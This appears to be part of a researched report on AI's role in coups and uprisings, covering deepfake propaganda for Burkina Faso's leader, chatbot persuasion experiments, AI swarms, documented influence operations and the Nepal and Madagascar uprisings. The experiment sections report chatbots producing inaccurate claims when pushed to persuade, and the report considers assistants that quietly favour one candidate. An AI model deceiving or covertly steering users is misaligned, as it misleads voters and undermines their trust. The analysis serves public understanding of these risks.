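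New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* describes several of the videos. One of the most popular opens with an imitation of the American singer R. Kelly at a piano, praying for "a soldier in a holy fight". In another, a likeness of the singer Selena Gomez sobs on her knees in a bulletproof vest. Others show Traoré launching satellites and producing smartphones, neither of which he has done.

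The first AI material appeared in January 2023, about four months after the coup, when videos spread on WhatsApp in which people who looked like American pan-Africanists declared their support for the new military government. They were avatars made with Synthesia, a commercial video tool, according to AI Incident Database's *Pro Ibrahim Traore information ecosystem*. The company banned the user, but nobody has identified the source. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* (2024) described accounts that seemed to use AI for their scripts and narration, one of which posted several videos praising Traoré.

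The AI Incident Database records at least 294 of the songs on 127 YouTube channels between March and May 2025, with more than 8.6 million views in total by the end of May. They averaged about 29,000 views each, though most probably reached few people while a handful drew large audiences.

Some of the fake speeches were even more popular. New Lines Magazine gives a figure of 26 million for one in which Traoré lists Africa's minerals and asks why its people are poor. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025) found that a single Facebook copy of another, more than 25 minutes long, had 626,000 likes. The description of the earliest version, on YouTube, called it "entirely fictional content" but also billed it as the speech the mainstream media didn't want people to hear.

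Many of the people who make these videos seem to be fans of Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, people making money from online attention, or both. Oguji Nnamdi Kenneth, a 33-year-old Nigerian, made an R. Kelly video that drew 1.8 million views, according to a BBC report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. He told the BBC that he admired Traoré and thought people would realise the video was AI. He earned $2,000 from it on YouTube, according to the report's Nigerian Pidgin version, *How influencers dey use deepfakes, celebrities and misinformation glorify Burkina Faso junta*. Several accounts that New Lines Magazine examined also sell courses on how to profit from viral AI videos. DAIDAC's *Inside the AI-driven Propaganda Elevating Burkina Faso's Leader, Ibrahim Traore* located nine channels with possible AI content in various parts of Africa and the United States.

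The evidence of state involvement is weaker. African Insider quotes an unnamed Burkinabe source who says that some makers want money and others work for the junta's online propaganda unit, known as BIR-C. The source calls the unit "a digital army", says that an activist in the United States leads it, and rules out direct links with Russia. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, repeats the same source's claims without independent confirmation.

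Russia helps to spread this kind of message. ISD's *Pro-Kremlin influencers targeting audiences in the Alliance of Sahel States* examined more than 500 items from six influencers who address people in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. But even the US military's ADF Magazine, which might be expected to blame Moscow, says it is unclear who made a widely shared fake of Beyoncé praising Traoré.

The material also spread far beyond Africa. Researchers at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw it reach Vanuatu, Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands in early April 2025 and Indonesia in late June. Much of it came through pages with odd histories. A fashion influencer and a comedy account, for example, had both abruptly switched to posting about Traoré. Local opposition accounts then used the material against their own governments. During a vote of no confidence in Papua New Guinea's prime minister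 in April 2025, one Facebook account posted a video presenting Traoré as a model for new leadership, which users shared more than 8,000 times.

### Did the videos win him support?

None of these investigators measured whether anyone's support for Traoré rose after watching a video. They counted views and likes, which include repeat viewers, hostile viewers and people who watched for only a few seconds. The 100 most popular TikTok videos in the New Lines Magazine sample had 144 million views, but the sample also covered the two rival generals in Sudan's war, so some of those views may have been for videos about them.

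The other evidence is anecdotal. John Mutuma, a law student in Nairobi, told the magazine that the clips "speak to a truth I feel inside" even when they aren't real. The journalist Samira Sawlani heard acquaintances in Kenya repeat lines about Traoré from WhatsApp and Instagram, and her landlady wished that Kenya had someone like him. HumAngle's *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints* reports that many fact-checks did not stop people believing the speeches. These accounts show that some people like the videos, but not whether the videos or the admiration came first, because people who already admire Traoré are more likely to look for the videos and to be shown more of them.

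Specialists cited in *The cyber-fueled cult of Ibrahim Traoré* (Olaigbe, 2026) disagree about how far Traoré's appeal extends. Nanjira Sambuli of the Carnegie Endowment thinks it reaches well beyond Burkina Faso. Folahanmi Aina, a political scientist in London, thinks it is mostly confined to countries that have had coups. The fact-checker Bilal Tairou says that Traoré's popularity at home is shallower than it looks and that social media has made "a small message look louder than it is". None of them cites a survey in the article. The enthusiasm has at least lasted, since Olaigbe was still writing about it in October 2026.

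Traoré had held power for about four months when the first avatars appeared and for two and a half years when the songs did, so the material legitimised a coup that had already succeeded. It may help him stay in power, because an officer thinking of overthrowing him has to guess whether crowds would resist, and a leader who looks adored is a riskier target. Making him look adored doesn't require AI. Supporters shared footage of an anti-government protest in Belgrade as if it showed marches for Traoré, according to the Pidgin version of the BBC report.

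The videos might also make people in other countries more willing to accept a future coup of their own. Sawlani fears that people who hear only of Traoré's invented successes will conclude that "democracy is overrated". This is plausible, but testing it would require asking people what they think of military rule before and after they watch the videos.

### What the chatbot experiments measured

Researchers have run much better tests of AI persuasion in one-to-one conversations. In an influential early study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with a chatbot, which reduced their belief. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Just the facts* (2025), examined why the dialogues work, and Boissin and colleagues found that they also work when the chatbot is presented as a human expert.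 Chatbots have also led people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, according to other work cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) is the largest study of what makes these conversations persuasive. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and used 19 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the average conversation took nine minutes. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

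A conversation with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, moved people by about 9 points. A 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.1, according to the baseline figures that Hackenburg and colleagues give in the accepted manuscript. They then varied one thing at a time:

| Change to the chatbot | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Telling it to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3 |
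| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | +2.3 |
| Giving it personal information about the user | +0.4 |

Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given that much of the worry about AI propaganda has been about messages fitted to each person's weaknesses. The third row matters more for who could use such a system, because choosing replies this way raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model.

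Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but many of the claims were wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining every persuasive setting had an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

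One model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent its evidence, so false claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. David Rand, a senior author, gave a simpler explanation for the errors in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. A chatbot persuades by making many claims, and when it is pushed to keep producing them, it runs out of true ones.

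### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in real elections. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 national elections. Each person said which candidate they favoured, exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates, and then stated their preference again. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025).

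In the United States, chatbots promoting a candidate moved voters by around 2 to 3 points overall on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5. A co-author quoted by Polskie Radio puts the second figure at 2.3. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

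Far fewer people changed how they planned to vote. Rand put the share at about one in 25 in the United States and one in ten in the other two countries, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle explains that a bot can make people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without making them like their own any less.

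The link between persuasion and inaccuracy appeared here too. The chatbots persuaded less when Lin and colleagues forbade them to use facts. Chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told all of them to be truthful.

### Better than experts, but not for long

Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, judged from these two studies that AI was a very good persuader but probably not a superhuman one. The 2026 experiments have made part of that judgement out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations with people in the UK. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

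Even so, the AI moved people by about 13 points, while the debaters moved them by 8.3. After coaching with the same AI, the debaters moved people by 9.7 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the AI to human typing speed and limited it to messages of human length. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. Even a general who speaks well would be limited by his typing speed if he tried to win over his officers by text message.

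Chatbots have also become more persuasive than campaign advertising. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 10,417 people, in which Claude models were about as persuasive as real advertisements. Less than a year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. A chatbot raised the share who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video by a human advocate. In the same study, the instruction to rely on facts made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so the 2025 method doesn't work for every model.

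Most of the change fades:

| Experiment | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (GPT-4o) | About 9 points | 36–42% of it after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 (United States) | 2–3 points | About a third of it after one month |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 (immigration) | About 13 percentage points | About 5 after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

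The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the figures for Chen and colleagues count people who came to support a policy, while the others are average movements along a scale. The last row has the longest follow-up. An effect of 1.9 points after most of a year is impressive for a single chat of about 15 minutes, and the human persuaders had no detectable effect by then. But 1.9 points is a small change in how someone feels about a policy.

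### Why a few points don't add up to a coup

An average shift of 3 points could mean that everybody moved by 3 or that one person in ten moved by 30. A person can also become more supportive of military rule and still oppose it, for example by moving from 20 to 30 on a scale of support. The experiments mostly asked about ordinary policies and candidates in lawful elections. Answering a survey also carries no risk, whereas people who join a coup or fight in an uprising risk prison or death. Argyle notes that people change their minds more readily about minor policies than about party loyalties or questions they see as moral.

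A chatbot's effect on people's attitudes is also a poor guide to its effect on their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked 14,779 people in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions and give money to the organisations behind them. Talking to the chatbot made people up to 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was the best or nearly the best at changing opinions but the worst at winning signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed.

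This suggests that AI may be more useful for getting sympathisers to act, which is closer to what an uprising requires, than for making converts. But the actions were easy and low-risk, like signing a petition. The risk of joining a protest depends on how many others come, so people deciding whether to go have to consider what others will do.

The same problem arises for soldiers. Suppose months of propaganda made the provincial officer in the earlier example value victory a fifth more, which is a generous assumption. The officer would still need about a 65% chance of success before joining, down from 67%. The general's broadcast raised the officer's estimate of that chance by far more in a few minutes. Propaganda that makes officers want victory more is much less effective than news that makes them expect it, unless the propaganda also persuades them that everyone else has changed sides.

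Outside a study, anyone using a chatbot to persuade people must first get them to talk to it. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with their bot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisements, 73 (less than 1%) sent the bot at least two messages. The researchers estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people reached. They put the cost at $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for video advertising. The comparison favors the chatbot, because they assumed it would work as well in real life as in the study but cut the effect of the videos to 1% of the measured figure.

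People also choose much of what they see. A paid participant stays in a political argument that the same person might close after one message at home, and somebody who dislikes Traoré can scroll past the songs. The songs also differ from the conversations in these experiments. They contain few factual claims and can't answer an objection, so the 9 or 13 points that a chatbot achieved aren't a reliable guide to their effect. The experiments also took place in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Poland, none of which is a fragile state.

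The effect could be larger or smaller in a place like Burkina Faso. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over humans was somewhat greater among people who knew less about an issue, which might make chatbots more powerful where a government has closed newspapers. But these studies used text conversations that lasted many minutes, with people who were comfortable reading and typing in English or another major language. Watching a video or listening to a voice note takes less effort.

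Since late 2025, a network of about ten accounts that imitate news outlets has also attacked the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. In March 2026 it spread an AI-made bulletin, apparently from Burkinabe state television, reporting that Traoré had sent two infantry battalions to defend Tehran. One copy got more than 500,000 views, according to allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States*. The same month, TikTok videos claiming that Donald Trump had ordered Traoré's arrest got more than 3 million views, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Ibrahim Traoré «arrêté par Trump»* (2026) reports. But Traoré appeared in public on 19 and 20 March.

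When all sides can publish freely, their propaganda partly cancels out. It cancels out less under a military government, which can silence journalists at home while its admirers post freely. Opposing material from abroad is often as false as the praise for the government, so a Burkinabe viewer may learn only to distrust everything.

### When small effects could count

A shift of a few points can still decide a close election. Suppose 10 million people vote and the winner leads by 20,000, so that the result would change if about 10,000 of the winner's voters switched sides. If 5 in every 100 conversations changed a vote, the losing side would need 200,000 conversations. That rate is roughly the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues found on immigration, and it is probably too high for a presidential candidate. At the response rate of the Meta advertisement, the losing side would have to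 reach more than 22 million people, over twice the number who voted.

The calculation changes if voters already talk every day to a chatbot that quietly favours one candidate. Nobody has to recruit them, and 200,000 conversations would involve only 2% of the voters. This possibility is the strongest reason not to dismiss the experiments. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and they are probably less suspicious of an assistant than of a campaign.

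Repeated conversations could also increase the effect. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that the measured effects are probably underestimates, because people encounter AI continually in real life. If each chat added 10 points and 40% of any shift survived each month, someone who had one chat a month would eventually be shifted by about 17 points just after each chat and 7 just before the next. But this assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which these experiments did not test. People may tire of the argument, or only those who never had strong views may move.

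Private conversation has another advantage for a persuader, since opponents can't answer what they don't see. They can rebut a television advertisement, but a million separate chats leave them and journalists little to examine. Privacy also hinders a plotter, though, because a thousand soldiers whom a chatbot has turned against the president still don't know about one another.

A narrow election result can lead to a crisis, and a leader who wins narrowly may then use lawful office to attempt a self-coup. Persuading voters in a close election therefore seems a more realistic route to illegal power than persuading a loyal army to switch sides. It also gives leverage to whoever controls the chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign has the same AI, the companies that supply it can decide which positions it will argue. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues,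 the four commercial models accepted their assigned side in every conversation, but the topics were wages and college fees.

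## Can networks of AI accounts bring crowds onto the streets?

Unlike a chatbot, which works on one person at a time in private, a network of fake accounts works in public and can make an opinion or a protest look more popular than it is. This could matter more to an uprising than persuasion does, because people who would stay away from a small protest may join one that looks large.

### From botnets to swarms

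Political operators have used fake accounts for many years. In an older botnet, software makes hundreds of accounts post the same messages on a schedule. The repetition can make a slogan look popular and can lead a platform's recommendation system, which chooses and ranks what each user sees, to show it to more people. But the accounts can't answer questions, and investigators can find them by their similarity, since large groups of unconnected users rarely post the same sentence in the same minute.

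Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe a possible successor, the AI swarm, in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy paper that *Science* published in January 2026. Each account in a swarm has a lasting identity and a memory of its past conversations. The accounts pursue a shared goal in different styles and need little human supervision. They adjust to people's reactions, so a user who argued with one would get a relevant reply.

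The main danger Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe is false consensus. People treat agreement among strangers as evidence, which is reasonable if the strangers formed their views separately but a mistake if one operator runs all the accounts. The researchers also suggest that swarms could work at the edges of social networks, where protests often start. Swarms could also help a leader carry out what amounts to a self-coup, they suggest, by spreading doubts about the courts and the election commission until voters accepted a postponed election.

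The idea that networks of AI accounts could bring crowds onto the streets is mostly a forecast. Language models have changed people's beliefs in experiments, and AI-made fakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues' main historical example, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, is weak evidence that fake accounts influence people. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held back such human-run operations. But the Russian accounts may also have failed because few people outside a small circle read them, which cheaper writing wouldn't change.

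Nobody has demonstrated a fully autonomous swarm on a real public. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) studied coordination among language-model agents only in a simulation. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. They describe four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to write or translate posts; at the second, people direct many accounts with separate personalities; at the third, AI agents change messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision; and at the fourth, the agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The researchers expect teams of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms, because local people have established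 accounts, know the slang and already have their neighbours' trust.

### What investigators have caught

Most of the operations that AI companies documented in 2025 and 2026 were at the first two levels, and most reached few people. In one of the earlier cases, an unknown group used Anthropic's Claude model to run 100 invented personas on Facebook and X for paying clients. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, according to The Hacker News (2025), though this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

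Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine more influence operations and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six.

| Operation | What the operators ran | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts written to look like public opinion | One |
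| French advertising agency with clients' politics for sale | About 70 fake news sites and more than 300 X accounts | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 X accounts | Two |
| Campaign about Sudan and the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | About 300 social media accounts | Three |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily items on a local FM radio station | Four |

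The number of accounts had little effect on the result. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic examined got little visible response. The operation in the Central African Republic reached more people because it had a radio station. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report that only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025 and that radio was the most widely used source of news in 38 African countries. They add that journalists, officials and politicians are more likely than others to be online, so a false impression could still reach everyone else through them.

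OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who generated seven posts with one request. Six X accounts published one each. The most successful post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 on an account with 827. With AI, writing the posts took almost no effort, but the operators still needed an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another campaign that had built Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but whose typical social media posts got few views.

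People whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group, ran the operation most like a swarm. They shared an AI agent with long-term memory files, so it could keep producing material without a person directing each session. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts while posing as him. A message from a friend is much more persuasive than one from a stranger. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on a scale that measures public spread, so the rating may understate the effect of deceiving a few dozen well-chosen people.

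These reports probably miss the most careful operators. Anthropic and OpenAI can only catch people who use their models, and anyone can run an openly available model on a private computer. OpenAI describes a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, which it refused to do. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly that campaign, which seems to have gone ahead with other tools. Investigators found only a small number of uses of the campaign's hashtag online.

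### A call to storm a prison

At least one recent network tried to start an uprising. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow the Islamic Republic. The researchers think an Israeli government agency or a contractor under its supervision most likely ran the accounts, but they could not prove it.

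On 23 June 2025, during its twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. During the strikes, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of the prison entrance exploding, and several international news outlets republished it as real. About half an hour later, the accounts began urging people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and told them the area was safe. Almost nobody saw most of these posts, though one got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. Fittarelli and colleagues found that the campaign failed to bring people to the prison.

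In the days before the strike, the same accounts had urged Iranians to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening, an established form of protest. They posted at least nine videos that seemed to show neighbourhoods doing this, with 20,000 to 60,000 views each. Some were other people's videos from earlier in the week, and at least one paired the sound of chanting with unrelated pictures. The videos were meant to make joining in look safer by making it look common. But residents of Tehran could check whether people were chanting by opening a window at eight, and the view counts don't show how many viewers were in Iran.

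The network used AI to make its pictures and videos, but it was not a swarm. The accounts repeated identical strings of hashtags, and most posts appeared during a normal working day in the Middle East, which suggests that a team of people ran them. A true swarm would be harder to detect, but it would still have to persuade people to go to a prison that aircraft had just bombed.

### One more person in the square

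*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed how a very small difference can decide whether a crowd forms. If a hundred people in a square have participation thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts to protest alone. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, two protesters are enough for the next person, and eventually all hundred are protesting.

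If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 99. This second crowd is almost exactly as angry as the first, but only one person protests, because everyone else needs at least two others to protest first.

A false impression can close the gap. Suppose the other 99 believe that one more person is already protesting. The two people with a threshold of 2 now count two protesters and join. That makes three real protesters, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until everyone has joined. The lie has to last only until those two people arrive, because each of them can then see two real protesters, which meets their threshold.

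The gap may be much wider. In another crowd of a hundred, one person will protest alone, five want to see 20 others first, and the other 94 want to see 40.

| Thresholds | Imaginary protesters people believe in | Real people who come out | Real people who stay after looking around |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| One at 0, five at 20, 94 at 40 | 19 | 6 | 1 |
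| One at 0, five at 20, 94 at 40 | 39 | 100 | 100, if about 40 arrive before anyone exposes the lie |

In the third row, the five people arrive, see five others instead of 20 and go home. The bigger lie in the last row would succeed, because real people would replace the imaginary ones. But this lie has to last until about 40 real people are in the square, whereas the smaller one had to last only until there were three. In a real city, people who live beside the square would look out of the window and tell their friends it was empty.

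Fake accounts are therefore most likely to matter when a protest is already close to growing by itself. An operator can't easily tell when that is, because nobody knows people's thresholds for joining. The operator might guess better by using a swarm to track people's reactions, but liking a post about a march doesn't show that someone would face the police.

Fakes about the loyalty of security forces are harder for residents to check than fakes about crowds, because residents can see how many people are in a street but not whether a policeman will obey an order to shoot. Africa Check examined a viral clip that people shared as proof that even security officers had turned against their government, and found signs that AI had generated it. Fakes of ordinary crowds are also common. Tariq (2025), in *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests*, debunked a series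 of AI-made clips of mass demonstrations, and DW found one from Kenya with over 477,000 views on TikTok. That clip circulated around real protests, and nobody has measured whether it brought anyone onto the streets.

A government can also use false impressions to keep people at home, and this may be easier. Suppose fake accounts persuade everyone in the first crowd, with thresholds from 0 to 99, that the lone protester has already left. The person with a threshold of 1 stays at home, and so does everyone else. Anyone who then looks outside sees an almost empty square, which seems to confirm the lie.

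### Do platforms cause protest or violence?

There is good evidence that social media can increase protest when real people use it to find one another. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studies the Russian protests of 2011 using the history of VK, Russia's main social network. VK's founder studied in St Petersburg, and his fellow students spread the network to their home cities. Some cities had more VK users years later because they had sent students to his university while he was there, rather than a few years earlier or later. The paper uses this difference because cities with many social media users also differ from cities with few in other ways, so a direct comparison would be misleading.

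A 10% increase in the share of a city's population using the Russian social network VK raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. People in cities with more VK users were, if anything, more supportive of the government, so the network seems to have made it easier to organise rather than making people angrier. This supports the threshold explanation, but the Russians who organised on VK turned up in person, which fake accounts can't do.

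Online hostility can also lead to violence. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that anti-refugee feeling on Facebook predicted attacks on refugees in Germany, especially in towns where more people used social media. The link weakened during internet and Facebook outages, which is hard to explain if the posts merely reflected local anger. Such attacks usually need only a few people, so they require much less coordination than an uprising.

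Experiments that changed what recommendation systems showed people have had smaller and less consistent effects, and they measured attitudes rather than protest turnout. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

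In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 American campaign. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect on each person was small, but a platform's owner could produce it in every user at once by changing the recommendation system, without creating any fake accounts. A swarm of AI accounts would have to get that system to promote its posts.

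### Nepal, September 2025

Nepal's government fell in September 2025, five days after it ordered the blocking of 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, for failing to register with the authorities. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and had been sharing pictures of the expensive lives of politicians' children. On 8 September thousands protested in Kathmandu, the capital, and police shot dead at least 19 people across the country. The government lifted the ban that night. The next day crowds set fire to parliament, and Prime Minister KP Sharma Oli resigned.

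The army took control of the streets but did not install one of its own officers as leader. Protesters debated what to do next on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, and an informal vote there favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She became interim prime minister on 12 September. This was an uprising rather than a coup. Good Authority's *Madagascar zipped from mass protests to a military coup* (2025) reports that a month later protesters were complaining that the new leaders were ignoring their concerns.

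### Madagascar, October 2025

Protests in Madagascar began on 25 September over cuts to water and electricity. *Gen Z, Digital Activism, and Regime Change in Madagascar* (Shi, 2025) reports that a Facebook page called "Gen Z Madagascar" already had more than 100,000 followers. Its supporters organised on Discord, where they asked Nepali activists for tactical advice. In case the government cut off the internet, they downloaded an app that sends messages by Bluetooth. They avoided having leaders whom the police could arrest.

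Earlier surveys had found that very few Malagasy people took part in protests, although the economy had been declining for decades. One would expect this if many people were discontented but had high thresholds for protesting. Université Gustave Eiffel describes how thousands of people, mobilised through social media, gathered in the centre of the capital, Antananarivo, within hours, and how pictures from there then set off protests elsewhere. The UN reported 22 deaths by the end of September, according to International IDEA's *President dismisses government amid deadly, youth-led protests* (2025). State media disputed the UN's figures, but CIVICUS Lens' *Madagascar's Gen Z uprising leads to uncertain future* reports that evidence of the violence brought more people onto the streets.

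Colonel Michael Randrianirina, of an elite army unit called CAPSAT, recorded a video urging his fellow officers to disobey orders to fire on protesters. On 11 October the unit joined the protesters and claimed command of all the armed forces. The next day the gendarmerie, which had been helping to suppress the protests, announced on national television that it would no longer use force. President Andry Rajoelina fled, and Randrianirina became president on 17 October.

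Shi argues that live broadcasts from the main square made the government's fall look inevitable, so that loyalty seemed "like a losing bet" to the security forces. Activists also identified masked gendarmes whom they accused of shooting at protesters, and published their names within hours. In terms of the earlier example, the crowds pushed officers towards changing sides by making them think the government was more likely to lose, and the published names did so by giving them more to fear from staying loyal.

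Shi is less convincing about how much of this depended on digital tools. He notes that Rajoelina needed three months of protest to take power in 2009, while his own government fell in under three weeks in 2025. But CAPSAT helped decide both events, and in 2025 it changed sides after 16 days. The fact that it mutinied sooner might explain much of the difference, although the protests may have caused it to do so.

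Soldiers illegally removed President Rajoelina, which made it a coup, although many young protesters believed that the army had simply joined their cause. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Cloaked in a Cause* argues that the new government used the uprising to make military rule look legitimate. The protesters had agreed that Rajoelina should go but had no shared plan for replacing him, while CAPSAT had a commander and weapons. An outsider who wanted a coup in a country like Madagascar wouldn't need to persuade its officers directly, because a large enough crowd could give them both a reason to act and an excuse.

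### No documented role for AI

Nobody has documented AI accounts helping to bring down either government. Shi's detailed description of the tools used in Madagascar does not mention AI. The fake accounts Shi describes were used on Rajoelina's side. Activists discovered that his ally, the president of the Senate, had used several to spread false information on Facebook, and the Senate president eventually resigned.

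The Rybar-linked user whom OpenAI banned had asked ChatGPT about options for a campaign to interfere in Madagascar, including by inflaming protests. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the plans. Russia welcomed Randrianirina's government early, and Daily Maverick reports that many people wondered whether Russia had played a part in the change of power. A sales proposal and a quick diplomatic welcome are weak evidence that it did, especially since power cuts of more than 12 hours a day had already given people a reason to protest.

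The tools that helped these movements are useful to anyone who faces an abusive government. Anonymous accounts protect people from arrest, and an AI system can translate an appeal into a minority language or help someone who writes badly describe what the police did. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues accept that personal AI could widen political participation if people disclose it and don't impersonate others. They also warn that genuine protest is hard to tell apart from malicious coordination, because real supporters often post in sudden bursts. A detector that looks for many accounts sharing one slogan within an hour could have flagged the young people of Antananarivo, and their government could have used the result to dismiss them as bots.

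## Does AI make extremist groups more dangerous?

Bringing down the governments of Nepal and Madagascar took thousands of people, but one person can carry out an extremist attack. AI might therefore make extremists more dangerous even if it never helps anyone gather a crowd.

Researchers and police discuss four ways violent extremists could use AI: propaganda, recruitment, research and planning. Propaganda is the best documented, and includes translating old material and making new images, songs and videos. Extremists could also have chatbots talk to possible recruits, so that one recruiter could run hundreds of conversations at once. Someone who has already decided on violence could ask a chatbot about a target or for help with a plan. There was little evidence that anyone used AI for research or planning until about 2025, and there is still little evidence of recruitment by chatbot.

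### What European police have seen

EU member states reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, according to the *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) by Europol, the EU's police agency. The authorities foiled 20 of these attacks, and three others failed. The 22 completed attacks killed six people. Police arrested 486 people for terrorist offences, which include spreading propaganda and sending money as well as planning attacks.

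| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All attacks (completed, failed and foiled) | 120 | 58 | 45 |
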